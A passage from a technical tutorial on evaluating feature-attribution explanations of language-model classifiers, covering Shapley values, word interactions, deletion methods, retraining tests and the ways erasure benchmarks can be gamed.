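infidelity = average over S of (Σ φᵢ − [s(x) − s(x∖S)])²

faithfulness correlation = correlation over S between Σ φᵢ and s(x) − s(x∖S)

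The best infidelity is 0 and the best correlation is 1. The correlation requires all the sets to contain the same number of words. Multiplying every attribution by ten leaves the correlation unchanged but usually makes the infidelity much worse.

### Two words that back each other up

Suppose a model scores versions of "a great, wonderful film" for the label "positive" as follows (the numbers are invented):

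| Words left in the review | Score |
|---|---|
| "great" and "wonderful" | 0.9 |
| only "great" | 0.9 |
| only "wonderful" | 0.9 |
| neither | 0.5 |

Deleting only "great" or only "wonderful" doesn't change the score, because the other word is still there. Leave-one-out therefore gives both words 0, the same as it would give a word that has no effect. These zeros are correct for single deletions, but they don't mean that neither word matters, since deleting both lowers the score by 0.4.

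The rationale "great" gets a perfect result on sufficiency but the worst result of any rationale in this example on comprehensiveness. Its sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 because the word alone is enough to keep the full score. Its comprehensiveness is also 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 because deleting the word leaves the score unchanged, so the decision does not depend on it. The rationale "great, wonderful" also has a sufficiency of 0, but its comprehensiveness is 0.4.

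Shapley values are a common way to give such words some credit. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For a review, the calculation removes the words and adds them back one at a time. A word's Shapley value is the change in the score when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. If "great" comes first, it raises the score from 0.5 to 0.9 and "wonderful" then adds nothing. In the other order, "wonderful" adds the 0.4 and "great" adds nothing. Each word therefore has a Shapley value of (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2.

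For a text of n words, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [s(x_S with i added) − s(x_S)]

The sum covers every set S that does not contain word i, and |S| is the number of words in S. The fraction is the share of orderings of the words in which exactly the words in S come before i. Twenty words have more than a million subsets, so SHAP, the best-known tool for computing these values, usually estimates them from a sample.

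Neither attribution describes the review completely. Deleting only "great" does not change the score, so the word's Shapley value of 0.2 is not the effect of deleting it. Deleting both words lowers the score by 0.4, even though their leave-one-out values add up to 0.

What is missing is the interaction. For two words it is

interaction = s(both) − s(first only) − s(second only) + s(neither)

which gives 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.4. The negative sign means that the words achieve less together than the sum of their separate effects, 0.4 + 0.4. This is the typical mark of redundancy.

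### A word whose effect changes sign

Negation produces an interaction in the other direction. Suppose the same model scores a review containing "not bad" like this:

| Words left in the review | Score |
|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.8 |
| only "not" | 0.5 |
| only "bad" | 0.1 |
| neither | 0.5 |

The interaction is 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.7. "Not" has no effect alone and "bad" lowers the score by 0.4, but together they raise it by 0.3. Using log-odds would not remove the interaction, which would be 3.6 for "not bad" and −2.2 for the earlier example of "great" and "wonderful".

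Leave-one-out gives "not" 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and "bad" 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The Shapley values are again averages over two orders. If "not" comes first, it adds 0, and "bad" then adds 0.3. If "bad" comes first, it adds −0.4, and "not" then adds 0.7. The averages are 0.35 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad".

| Deleted | Actual fall | Sum of leave-one-out values | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
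| "bad" | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.05 |
| both | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

The two methods differ on whether "bad" counts for or against the label "positive". In this review, where "not" is present, "bad" raises the score. Averaged over contexts with and without "not", it lowers the score slightly. Both results are true of the model, so a heat map could correctly show "bad" in either green or red. To interpret the colour, a reader needs to know whether the method measures the word's effect in this review or its average effect across contexts.

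Comprehensiveness is also harder to interpret here. The rationale "not" has a comprehensiveness of 0.7, while the fuller rationale "not bad" has 0.3, because deleting both words also removes the criticism that "not" was cancelling. An evaluator who looked for the highest value would choose the less complete rationale.

Real models show the same pattern. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words one by one gave both "never" and "fails" positive values, while one that looks for interactions found the double negative. Hiding "never" alone turned the model's score from positive to negative.

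### Why a correct total proves little

The Shapley values for "not bad" add up to 0.3, which is the difference between the scores with and without the two words. The total matches this difference for every model, so the match is not evidence that the method has separated the words' contributions. The score goes from 0.5 to 0.5 to 0.8 when the words are added in one order, and from 0.5 to 0.1 to 0.8 in the other. The steps add up to 0.3 in both orders, so the words' average steps, which are their Shapley values, do too.

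Shapley values divide each interaction equally among the words involved. "Not" gets its separate effect of 0 plus half of 0.7, and "bad" gets −0.4 plus the other half. A reader who sees only the totals, 0.35 and −0.05, cannot tell how much of each depends on the other word.

Two different models can therefore have the same Shapley values. In an additive model that starts at 0.5 and adds 0.2 for "great" and 0.2 for "wonderful", each word has a Shapley value of 0.2, the same as in the redundant model, and the values add up to the correct total in both. But deleting "great" lowers the additive model's score by 0.2 and leaves the redundant model's score unchanged, so only a test that deletes the words separately can distinguish the two models.

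Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a much more general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They call an attribution method complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of reference inputs, the baseline. They call it linear if, for an additive model, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own contribution. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions. Suppose a user wants to know whether slightly increasing one feature would raise or lower the output. For any such attribution and any behaviour near the input, they construct a model with both that attribution and that behaviour. If a user's rule for reading attributions is guaranteed to detect an effect at least 80% of the time, it raises false alarms about as often for some models without that effect.

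The construction works because the attributions must add up to the change in output from the baseline, which may be far from the input. Suppose a model has one feature, x, and outputs 4x − x². The output rises from 0 at a baseline of x = 0 to 3 at x = 3, so the attribution must be 3. But increasing x slightly from 3 would lower the output. A model with one feature has no interactions, so even for an additive model, an attribution can be wrong as a prediction about small changes.

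This is a worst-case theorem about rich classes of models, and Bilodeau and colleagues exempt linear ones. It also requires features with more than a few possible values, so it does not directly cover words that are either present or absent. Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in ordinary models. On eight tabular and image datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at determining whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs with the relevant changes, which for a text means deleting the word in question.

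*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. The argument relies on there being several equally good models that use different features. For example, one model might use "tedious" where another uses "overlong". The argument does not show that the contributions of features interact within any one model.

### Which tests need additivity

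Infidelity depends on additivity most directly. If an attribution has an infidelity of 0 across every possible set S of deleted words, then s(x∖S) always equals s(x) minus the sum of the deleted words' attributions, which is what it means for the score to be additive. If the score has interactions, no attribution can reach an infidelity of 0.

In the "not bad" example, the infidelity averaged over the three deletions in the table is 0.163 for leave-one-out and 0.082 for the Shapley values. No attribution can bring it below 0.054, which is reached by giving 0.47 to "not" and 0.07 to "bad". An evaluator can find this minimum for any text by using least squares to fit the attributions to the observed falls. A published infidelity is much more informative when the minimum is reported with it, because readers can then separate the error due to the explanation from the error that the format makes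 unavoidable.

The choice of deletions also affects which attribution scores best. In the example used by Shanklin and colleagues, the evaluator deletes only one feature at a time. Infidelity then measures only how close the attributions are to the leave-one-out values, so those values score 0 by definition and the test no longer depends on additivity. If the evaluator always deleted both words of "not bad", the Shapley values would get the perfect score instead. A report should therefore state how many words each deletion removed.

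Faithfulness correlation is slightly less sensitive to interactions between words. If every pair of words in a text had the same interaction, the falls in the model's output from deleting sets of a given size would all differ from the sums of the leave-one-out values by the same amount, and the correlation would still be 1. Unequal interactions, such as those in a review with one negation, lower the correlation.

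Comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the effect of a set of words whether or not the score is additive. Deleting "great" and "wonderful" together lowers the score by 0.4, however the words interact. But an evaluator who builds the rationale by ranking words singly and taking the top few is assuming additivity. If the score is additive, the words with the largest single effects also have the largest joint effect, but otherwise they may not. In a four-feature example by Shanklin and colleagues, rescaled to probabilities, deleting the features one at a time lowers the score by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Deleting the top two together lowers it by 0.70, but deleting the bottom two together lowers it by 0.95. A low comprehensiveness for a top-two rationale could thus reflect the way the evaluator chose the words rather than an error in the numbers used to rank them. Someone who reports that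 a rationale has a comprehensiveness of 0.4 and concludes that "great" is worth some part of it is also assuming additivity.

AOPC also measures joint effects, but it scores an order in which words are deleted one at a time. If we add the neutral word "film" to "great" and "wonderful" and delete the three words in turn, the order "great, wonderful, film" gives cumulative falls of 0, 0.4 and 0.4, which average to an AOPC of 0.27. The orders "great, film, wonderful" and "film, great, wonderful" both give falls of 0, 0 and 0.4, for an AOPC of 0.13. Putting a useful word first doesn't raise the AOPC until its substitute has also been deleted.

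| Measure | When it needs additivity |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | When someone adds the values up, or reads 0 as "the model did not use this word" |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | When the evaluator ranks words singly to build the set, or credits the result to single words |
| AOPC | When the evaluator expects the words with the largest single effects to give the best order |
| Faithfulness correlation | Always for sets of two or more words, apart from scale and a constant |
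| Infidelity | Always, unless each deletion removes only one word |

### Whether transformers can be additive

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove that a transformer cannot represent an additive model, except in trivial cases such as a constant output or one that depends only on the first word. A text that repeats one word shows why. If "perfect" contributes 1.5 to the log-odds, an additive model gives "perfect perfect" 3.0 and "perfect perfect perfect" 4.5, apart from a constant. In a transformer, each attention layer takes a weighted average of lists of numbers, one for each word. The average of two identical lists is the same as the average of three, so the output does not change with the number of repetitions. This is true however many layers there are, because each one receives identical lists from the layer before.

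The proof leaves out positional embeddings, the numbers that encode each word's position in a transformer. With them, the model could in principle count the repetitions. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size could not learn to undo the averaging for all possible texts. To test this, they made artificial texts from ten words with fixed weights, so that the log-odds of the label were exactly additive, and trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on them. When "perfect" was repeated, the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, while simple fully connected networks roughly learned the correct sums. SHAP should have given each "perfect" a value of 1.5 at every text length, but for BERT and GPT-2 the values were too high in short texts and too low in long ones.

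An evaluator does not need exact additivity over all texts. A heat map of one review only has to be right about versions of that review, most of which do not consist of one repeated word. Leemann and colleagues' results for real reviews are therefore more relevant. They deleted up to ten random tokens (words or parts of words) and used several kinds of explanation to predict the change in the log-odds. The additive methods, including LIME and SHAP, made errors of similar size. An alternative that gives each word two numbers had up to 70% less squared error than the best additive method.

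This alternative, called SLALOM, copies the averaging in a transformer:

log-odds = Σ αᵢvᵢ, with αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Here vᵢ is a word's value, or the log-odds it would produce alone, and sᵢ is its importance, which determines its weight against the other words. The formula explains redundancy well. If "great" and "wonderful" each have a value of 2.2 and far outweigh the rest of the review, the average is about 2.2 (a probability of 0.9) whether the review contains one or both. The formula cannot explain "not bad", because "not" alone gives log-odds of 0, "bad" alone gives −2.2, and no average of these can reach the +1.4 they give together. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM does not cover the meaning of phrases.

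### How large interactions are in practice

Every score can be written as a sum of interactions if one allows interactions among any number of words. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) gives the general formula for a set S:

I_S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · s(x_T), over all sets T contained in S

For a single word this is its separate effect, and for two words it is the interaction calculated above. A text of 20 words has about a million such terms, but most are negligible, which makes it possible to search for the important ones in long texts.

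SPEX does so for inputs with up to about 1,000 parts. It replaces chosen sets of words with a mask, runs the model on each version, and fits a function with few interactions to the scores. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needed about a tenth as many runs. When several words interact strongly, smaller groups of the same words usually do too, and ProxySPEX uses decision trees to exploit this. One explanation still takes thousands of runs for a text of a few hundred words.

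Both groups measure success as R², the share of the variation in the score across random maskings that an explanation predicts. They call this faithfulness, although it concerns only the model's behaviour. Kang and colleagues report an improvement of up to about 20% over methods that score words individually. Butler and colleagues report an average improvement of about 15% to 25% across three text datasets and one of captioned images. As the number of maskings grew, the fit with interactions kept improving but the fit of the additive model levelled off, so a lack of data does not explain the difference. Removing sets of words chosen by accounting for interactions also changed the output over 20% more than removing sets chosen by individual importance.

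Butler and colleagues add that SHAP's R² can be below 0, which is worse than predicting the average score every time. This is less surprising given the "not bad" example, where the best additive model has an R² of 0.51 over the four versions and the Shapley values have an R² of 0.01. Shapley values divide up a total and are not designed to predict the score of each version.

Interactions can also explain errors. Kang and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini about a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. The model gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the most harm to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among both occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar puzzle. Confirming this would still require rewording the combination and checking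 whether the answer improves.

*SPEX* and *ProxySPEX* tested models that are rather small by current standards, but studies from 2026 also find interactions in other language models. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) compared models from several families. For each predicted word or part of a word, it found 2 to 22 interactions that the models shared and 58 to 78 that they did not. The shared interactions were generally stronger and involved fewer words.

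### When additivity is close enough

A heat map can be useful even if additivity does not hold everywhere. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions. One possible reason is that answering a question often means combining facts from different sentences. Additivity might also hold near one input even if it fails elsewhere.

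Some measurements support this defence. *Model Hypnosis* (2026) reports that single effects accounted for 87.3% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's output for lists of ten items, and that adding the effects of pairs raised this to 96.8%. Single effects account for 67% of the variance in the "great, wonderful" example and 51% in "not bad". But items in a list probably interact less than the words of a sentence. A high average can also hide important exceptions. A 200-word review may be almost additive except for "not bad", and the decision may depend on that phrase.

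Staying near one input does not guarantee additivity, because even the smallest deletion removes a whole word, and removing a word such as "not" can change how other words affect the prediction. Whether additivity is a good enough approximation therefore depends on the words and the text, and the evaluator can measure how closely it holds.

### Deleting pairs first

Before using any test that adds up attributions, the evaluator can check how well single deletions add up in the texts at hand:

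1. Score the full text, then score it with each word deleted in turn.
2. Delete pairs of words and record the fall for each pair.
3. For each pair, calculate the gap: LOO(i) + LOO(j) − [s(x) − s(x∖{i, j})].
4. Compare the gaps with the single effects that the explanation is supposed to show.

If the score is additive, every gap is 0. In the examples, the gaps equal the interactions: 0 + 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 for "great" and "wonderful", and 0.7 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.7 for "not" and "bad". In a longer text, the gap includes the pair's own interaction and all larger interactions that involve both words. Some of the gap may also arise because deletion damages the sentence, so the evaluator should repeat the check with another way of removing words.

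A 20-word text has 190 pairs of words, so the whole check takes 211 runs, but a 300-word text has 44,850 pairs, so the evaluator has to test a sample. A random sample shows the typical gap but will probably miss the few pairs with large gaps, so the evaluator should add neighbouring words, negations with the words they modify, words of similar meaning, and all pairs within the rationale. Choosing pairs by their attributions is risky because redundant words can both have a leave-one-out value of 0. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026), which examines pairs of tokens in eight Gemma 3 models, also points out that adding up single attributions misses pairs whose numbers cancel.

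No fixed threshold separates small gaps from large ones. If a heat map gives its main words scores between 0.2 and 0.4, gaps of 0.01 hardly matter, but gaps of 0.2 make sums of the scores unreliable. The evaluator should report the median gap and the largest ones, and say whether the scores are probabilities or log-odds.

Deleting words in pairs can miss interactions among three or more words. If a review contains "great", "wonderful" and "superb", and any one of them is enough for a score of 0.9, deleting one or two leaves the score unchanged, so all the pairwise gaps are 0. Deleting all three lowers the score to 0.5. It is therefore worth deleting the whole rationale too and comparing the fall in score with the sum of the falls from single deletions.

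If only a few word pairs have large gaps, the evaluator can treat each pair as a single unit. "Not bad" then gets one attribution of 0.3, the amount the model's output falls when the phrase is deleted, and the evaluator can repeat the check using the whole phrase. If large gaps are common, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can still measure the effect of a stated set of words, but a poor score on infidelity or faithfulness correlation is evidence against a particular attribution only if another attribution does clearly better on the same deletions.

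## How the method of deletion changes the result

Erasure tests also rely on the model handling out-of-distribution inputs, such as "a sometimes film", normally. A model could be additive on ordinary reviews and still give such texts arbitrary scores. Each way of deleting a word produces a different kind of unusual text, so two evaluators who delete words differently can test the same explanations of the same model and disagree about which is best.

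### Missing words and broken sentences

In the earlier example, deleting "tedious" from "a sometimes tedious film" lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.50. Suppose that deleting "a", which expresses no opinion, lowers it to 0.65. The fall for "a" suggests that the model reacts to damaged sentences, so damage may also explain part of the fall for "tedious". The evaluator cannot correct for this by subtracting 0.15, because a missing adjective may disturb the model more or less than a missing article.

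Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the effect can be for images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour, a trained classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed to recognise the objects, so the original classifier must have failed mainly because it had never seen such images. Neighbouring pixels are more redundant than neighbouring words, so the effect may be smaller for text.

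Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object that for a single trained model, there is no doubt that removing the words changed the score. They are concerned instead with what determines the score of the altered text. Imagine a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To test a word, the evaluator replaces it with the mask symbol, a placeholder from BERT's original training. Every altered input is then just the mask symbol, which never occurred in the sentiment data, so its score depends largely on the random seed and the training settings. If the symbol scores 0.3 with one seed and 0.6 with another, a word that scores 0.9 gets an importance of 0.6 or 0.3, even though the sentiment data were the same.

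The statement "replacing this word with this symbol lowers the score by 0.3" is true of the model whether or not the premise holds. The evaluator needs the premise to conclude that the model has learned to rely on the word.

### What each way of deleting keeps and distorts

| Deletion method | What it keeps | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the word out | No foreign symbol enters the text | Length, word positions and grammar change, and the remaining words may take on a new meaning |
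| Replace it with the mask symbol | Length and the positions of the other words | The model may have forgotten the symbol while training for its task |
| Replace it with padding or zeros | Length and positions | Models rarely meet these fillers in the middle of a sentence |
| Hide it from the attention layers | Length and positions, without a filler | Gaps in mid-sentence are unusual, and the evaluator needs access to the model's internals |
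| Substitute a likely word | Usually a fluent text | The new word brings its own evidence, or the same evidence as the old one |
| Delete it and retrain | The new model is familiar with the altered texts | The new model is not the one to be explained |

Hase and colleagues compared five of these methods on BERT and RoBERTa, with ten models for each combination of network and dataset. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured how much accuracy each model kept. Hiding words from attention and using the mask symbol worked best. Cutting words out was up to 4.72 percentage points worse for RoBERTa on the SST-2 film reviews, and using zeros was up to 10.45 points worse for BERT. Substituting likely words was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. Low accuracy is only an indirect sign of unfamiliar input, because substituted words may also lower accuracy by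 expressing the wrong opinion in ordinary language.

Substitution can also understate the importance of a word that is easy to predict. Input marginalisation, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses BERT to suggest words for the gap and averages the classifier's scores over them, weighted by each word's probability. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) give the example "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff". When "hot" is removed, BERT predicts it with a probability of 0.9997, so the averaged score can differ from the original by at most 0.0003. The method therefore gives "hot" almost no importance, however the classifier uses it. The attribution stayed near zero even when Pham and colleagues randomised weights in the classifier.

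### Explanations that match the test

Ju and colleagues showed that an evaluator can make any of three attribution methods win by choosing how to alter the text. They trained BERT on SST-2 and explained its decisions with the following methods:

- Leave-one-out cuts each word from the text.
- Marg is input marginalisation, which substitutes likely words.
- HEDGE scores a span of text by padding everything outside it and measuring how far the prediction is from the decision boundary.

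They then altered 20% of the words in each review and calculated AOPC, for which higher values are better:

| Method | Words cut | Words replaced by likely ones | Words padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each method scored best when the test altered the text in the way most similar to the method's own. A second measure, based on the area under the curve of the score, put the same three methods first. Ju and colleagues explain that an erasure test is itself an attribution method. If the evaluator cuts only one word, the fall in the score is that word's leave-one-out value. The test therefore measures how closely one attribution method agrees with another, and methods that delete words in the same way tend to agree.

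For the padded column, Ju and colleagues padded the words each method rated unimportant, so the test resembles sufficiency more than comprehensiveness. HEDGE's win there may come from this change as well as from the filler. Marg's lead in the middle column is only 0.013. But Pham and colleagues independently found the same reversal, and by larger margins when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, leave-one-out had the better (lower) area under the curve when they cut words, at 0.251 against 0.391 for marginalisation, but marginalisation did better when they replaced words, at 0.282 against 0.333.

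Kim and colleagues reported that marginalisation was better than leave-one-out, based on one dataset and a test that replaced words with BERT's suggestions. Pham and colleagues found no evidence that it was better in four tests of other kinds. In general, a new method's better score is weak evidence when the test uses the same style of deletion as the method.

Ju and colleagues conclude that nobody should use erasure tests to compare attributions, because no way of altering the text is known to be the faithful one. Their conclusion is reasonable if the comparison is meant to show which attribution describes the model's reasoning. But some practical questions specify the alteration. For example, job applicants may want to know what would happen if they left a sentence out of a letter. Cutting the sentence is then the right deletion, and leave-one-out's advantage in the test is fair.

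### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues' solution, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", makes the altered inputs familiar by training new models on them:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test input.
2. Remove the highest-ranked part of each input, for example 10%.
3. Train new models from scratch on the altered training data, using several seeds.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test data, and compare it with that of models trained after random removal.

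On three image datasets, gradients, integrated gradients and a related method did no better than random removal at finding the informative pixels.

ROAR can make a correct attribution look wrong when words are redundant. Model A, for example, used "tedious" in a collection where "tedious" and "overlong" always occurred together. A correct attribution identifies "tedious", but after that word is deleted, a new model can learn to use "overlong" and be just as accurate. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) therefore introduced a recursive version for text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. After each round, they compute new attributions from the retrained model and also mask the words these identify, which in this example would include "overlong". For hospital notes of patients with diabetes, gradients did better than random masking only in this version.

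The score is the area between the accuracy curves for random masking and for masking guided by the explanation, as a percentage of what that area would be if accuracy fell to its minimum immediately. A score of zero means the explanation did no better than random masking. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, integrated gradients scored −13.9% for an LSTM and 56.7% for RoBERTa.

Retraining can also create new clues to the label. Because the attributions explain the correct label, masking may remove "bad" from negative reviews but leave it in positive ones such as "not bad at all". A new model can then learn that "bad" indicates praise. Madsen and colleagues observed slight increases in performance as they masked more words, and argue that this leakage can make an explanation look less faithful but never more faithful. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent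 "blurriness bias" in ROAR generally, a particular concern for image heat maps.

The larger problem is that the retrained models are not the model that produced the decision. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. A fall in accuracy shows only that the deleted words carried information about the label that the remaining words lacked. The original model may have ignored the deleted words.

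Hooker and colleagues' own artificial data illustrate the difference. Each example had 16 features:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

Here the label depends only on whether z is positive, η is noise shared by all the features, and ε is separate noise. Only four entries of a are nonzero, so only four features depend on z. Hooker and colleagues removed the other twelve first, as the worst possible ranking would. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they count as a false success because the ranking was bad. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they began removing the four informative features.

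But a linear model trained on all 16 features benefits from using the other twelve, because they help it estimate η and subtract it. The quick fall in accuracy probably reflects this use. The retrained models could cancel the noise using the four informative features alone, so ROAR correctly identified which features contained the information about the label, but not which features the original model used.

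To apply a ROAR result to the original model, an evaluator has to assume that models trained on different texts rely on the same words. This assumption is stronger than the contested half of the model assumption, which applies only to models that make the same predictions. Madsen and colleagues therefore describe their test as an evaluation of an architecture, and Shanklin and colleagues exclude ROAR from their framework because it intervenes on the model.

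### Training the model to read texts with gaps

An alternative is to train a single model on both complete and incomplete texts, then use it both to make the decisions and to test the explanations. For every training text, Hase and colleagues added a copy that kept only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between deletion methods almost disappeared.

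The erasure scores changed too. Hase and colleagues searched for good rationales by trying random ones and keeping the best. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the comprehensiveness of these rationales was 55.78 points for ordinary models and 31.62 for models trained with gaps. They suggest that words whose removal sends the model's confidence to an extreme are easier to find when the altered texts are unfamiliar to the model. They warn against preferring ordinary models for seeming easier to explain.

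On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, even the order of two methods changed. Lower sufficiency is better:

| Method | Ordinary BERT | BERT trained with gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 |
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 |

The 95% confidence intervals of the two methods do not overlap in either column. An evaluator who tested the models trained with gaps would therefore recommend LIME, and one who tested the ordinary models would recommend Anchors.

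Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, varied the share of masked words from 0% to 100% in half of each training batch and left the other half complete. On average over 16 datasets, this did not reduce RoBERTa's performance on complete texts, though training took up to about twice as long. They also tested the models on texts with every word masked. Only the length of such a text is left, so a model that can handle masks should do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. Ordinary RoBERTa models did worse than this, but those trained with masks did not. In most cases, a statistical test on the models' internal representations also found no sign that the masked texts were unfamiliar, although such a test cannot prove that they are familiar.

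Leave-one-out and a search for the best masking order gave the most faithful explanations by Madsen and colleagues' measure. They expected this because both methods use masking, but Ju and colleagues' objection also applies here. Training the model on masked text makes the altered text familiar to it, but explanations produced in the same way as the test still have an advantage.

These results do not transfer to a model trained in the usual way. Training with masks can lead a model to rely on more words, even if its accuracy on complete texts stays the same. Madsen and colleagues therefore require the measured model to be the one that is deployed. A developer can meet this condition by deploying the model trained with masks, but an auditor of an existing model usually cannot.

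### Models and explanations optimised for the score

Researchers can also choose a rationale by searching directly for the words that give the best erasure score, rather than by using an attribution. Hase and colleagues started from ten random rationales and repeatedly made small changes, keeping those that improved the score. For ordinary models on BoolQ, this search reached a comprehensiveness of 72.78 points, compared with 52.02 for LIME. The search finds words whose joint removal strongly affects the model, but its high score is not independent evidence of faithfulness, because the search used the same score to choose the words.

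A developer can also change the model. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, added a detector to a film-review classifier. It recognises whether a text is complete, contains only the rationale or lacks the rationale. Complete texts go to the original classifier, so its predictions and explanations stay the same on ordinary reviews. For a text without its rationale, the system reports a confidence of 0 in the original label, and for a rationale alone it reports 1. The effect on comprehensiveness was large:

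| Source of the rationale | Original classifier | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random words scored higher with the detector than any method did without it. The modified system's score does fall when those words are missing, so the result correctly describes its behaviour on altered texts. But it gives no information about how the system processes complete reviews.

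Masked training does not prevent every such trick. For example, an explanation method could reveal its label by highlighting a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". EVAL-X, which scores explanations with a separate model trained on randomly masked texts, was designed to catch this kind of encoding, but Hsia and colleagues found two simple encodings that received the best possible scores.

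### Comparing erasure scores between models

Even without manipulation, a higher erasure score for one model does not mean that its explanations are more faithful. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two additive models whose four features are all present:

score 1 = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

score 2 = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Both scores start at 1, and the weights are perfect attributions. Deleting the features one by one in the correct order lowers score 1 by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which gives an AOPC of 0.75. Score 2 falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which gives an AOPC of 0.90. The second AOPC is higher only because that model depends mostly on one feature.

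The highest possible AOPC also varies between real models. On short Yelp reviews, it was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDb and 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp, so an AOPC of 0.25 would be close to the best for one and poor for the other. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that compared unadjusted values across models. They propose

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

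Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of deletion. An approximate search that keeps the five best partial orders at each step is usually enough, and takes about a minute for 100 words with BERT on a fast graphics processor. But for models trained on one news dataset, the search had to keep 1,000 partial orders at each step.

Normalisation changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of explanation methods within a model. For sufficiency on longer Yelp reviews, the rank correlation between the original and normalised results was 0.47 for models and 0.97 for explanation methods. An evaluator who compares methods on a single model can therefore usually skip normalisation. Normalisation also does not solve the problem of unfamiliar texts, because the limits it uses are themselves scores of masked texts and will be erratic if the model reacts erratically to masks.

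### Models that generate text

Generative language models often have no mask symbol, because they learn by predicting the next word. For GPT-2, Edin and colleagues used the symbol that marks the end of a text, which is unusual in the middle of a sentence. Madsen and colleagues suggest adding masks to the input during training while keeping next-word prediction as the task, but they left this to future work. For models that follow instructions, they mention explaining in the prompt that some passages may be redacted. This instruction may itself affect the answer, so the complete text needs it too.

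The 2025 results for SPEX and ProxySPEX also depend on the choice of filler, because another way of removing words could give different R² values and perhaps different interactions.

### Running the test with more than one deletion method

An evaluator comparing explanation methods on one model can check how far the result depends on the deletion method:

1. Fix the output to be explained, the scale of the score and the share of words to delete.
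2. Choose at least two deletion methods with different side effects, such as cutting words and masking them. At least one should differ from the method used to produce each explanation.
3. Delete the same number of random words from each text, many times. If an explanation selects mostly adjectives, include random sets with as many adjectives, because deleting articles does a different kind of damage.
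4. Measure the model's accuracy after the random deletions. If it collapses under one deletion method, give little weight to results from that method.
5. Rank the explanation methods separately for each deletion method, with confidence intervals, and report whether the order stays the same.

In Ju and colleagues' results, leave-one-out and Marg swap ranks when the test replaces words instead of cutting them, but HEDGE ranks last both times. The evaluator could report that HEDGE was worse than the other two at finding words that change the score when cut or replaced. The order of leave-one-out and Marg depends on the deletion method, so the report should give both results and name the method used for each.

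## Testing explanations that language models write

A post-hoc explanation is a self-explanation that a language model writes after its answer, so it cannot have influenced the answer. A chain of thought can influence the answer because the model writes it first and reads it together with the question when producing the answer. But the model may still answer from the question alone. Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought before they answer.

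Evaluators test both kinds of text by changing something and asking the model again. To infer the model's reasoning from the new answer, they need the same assumptions as when they test attributions and surrogates.

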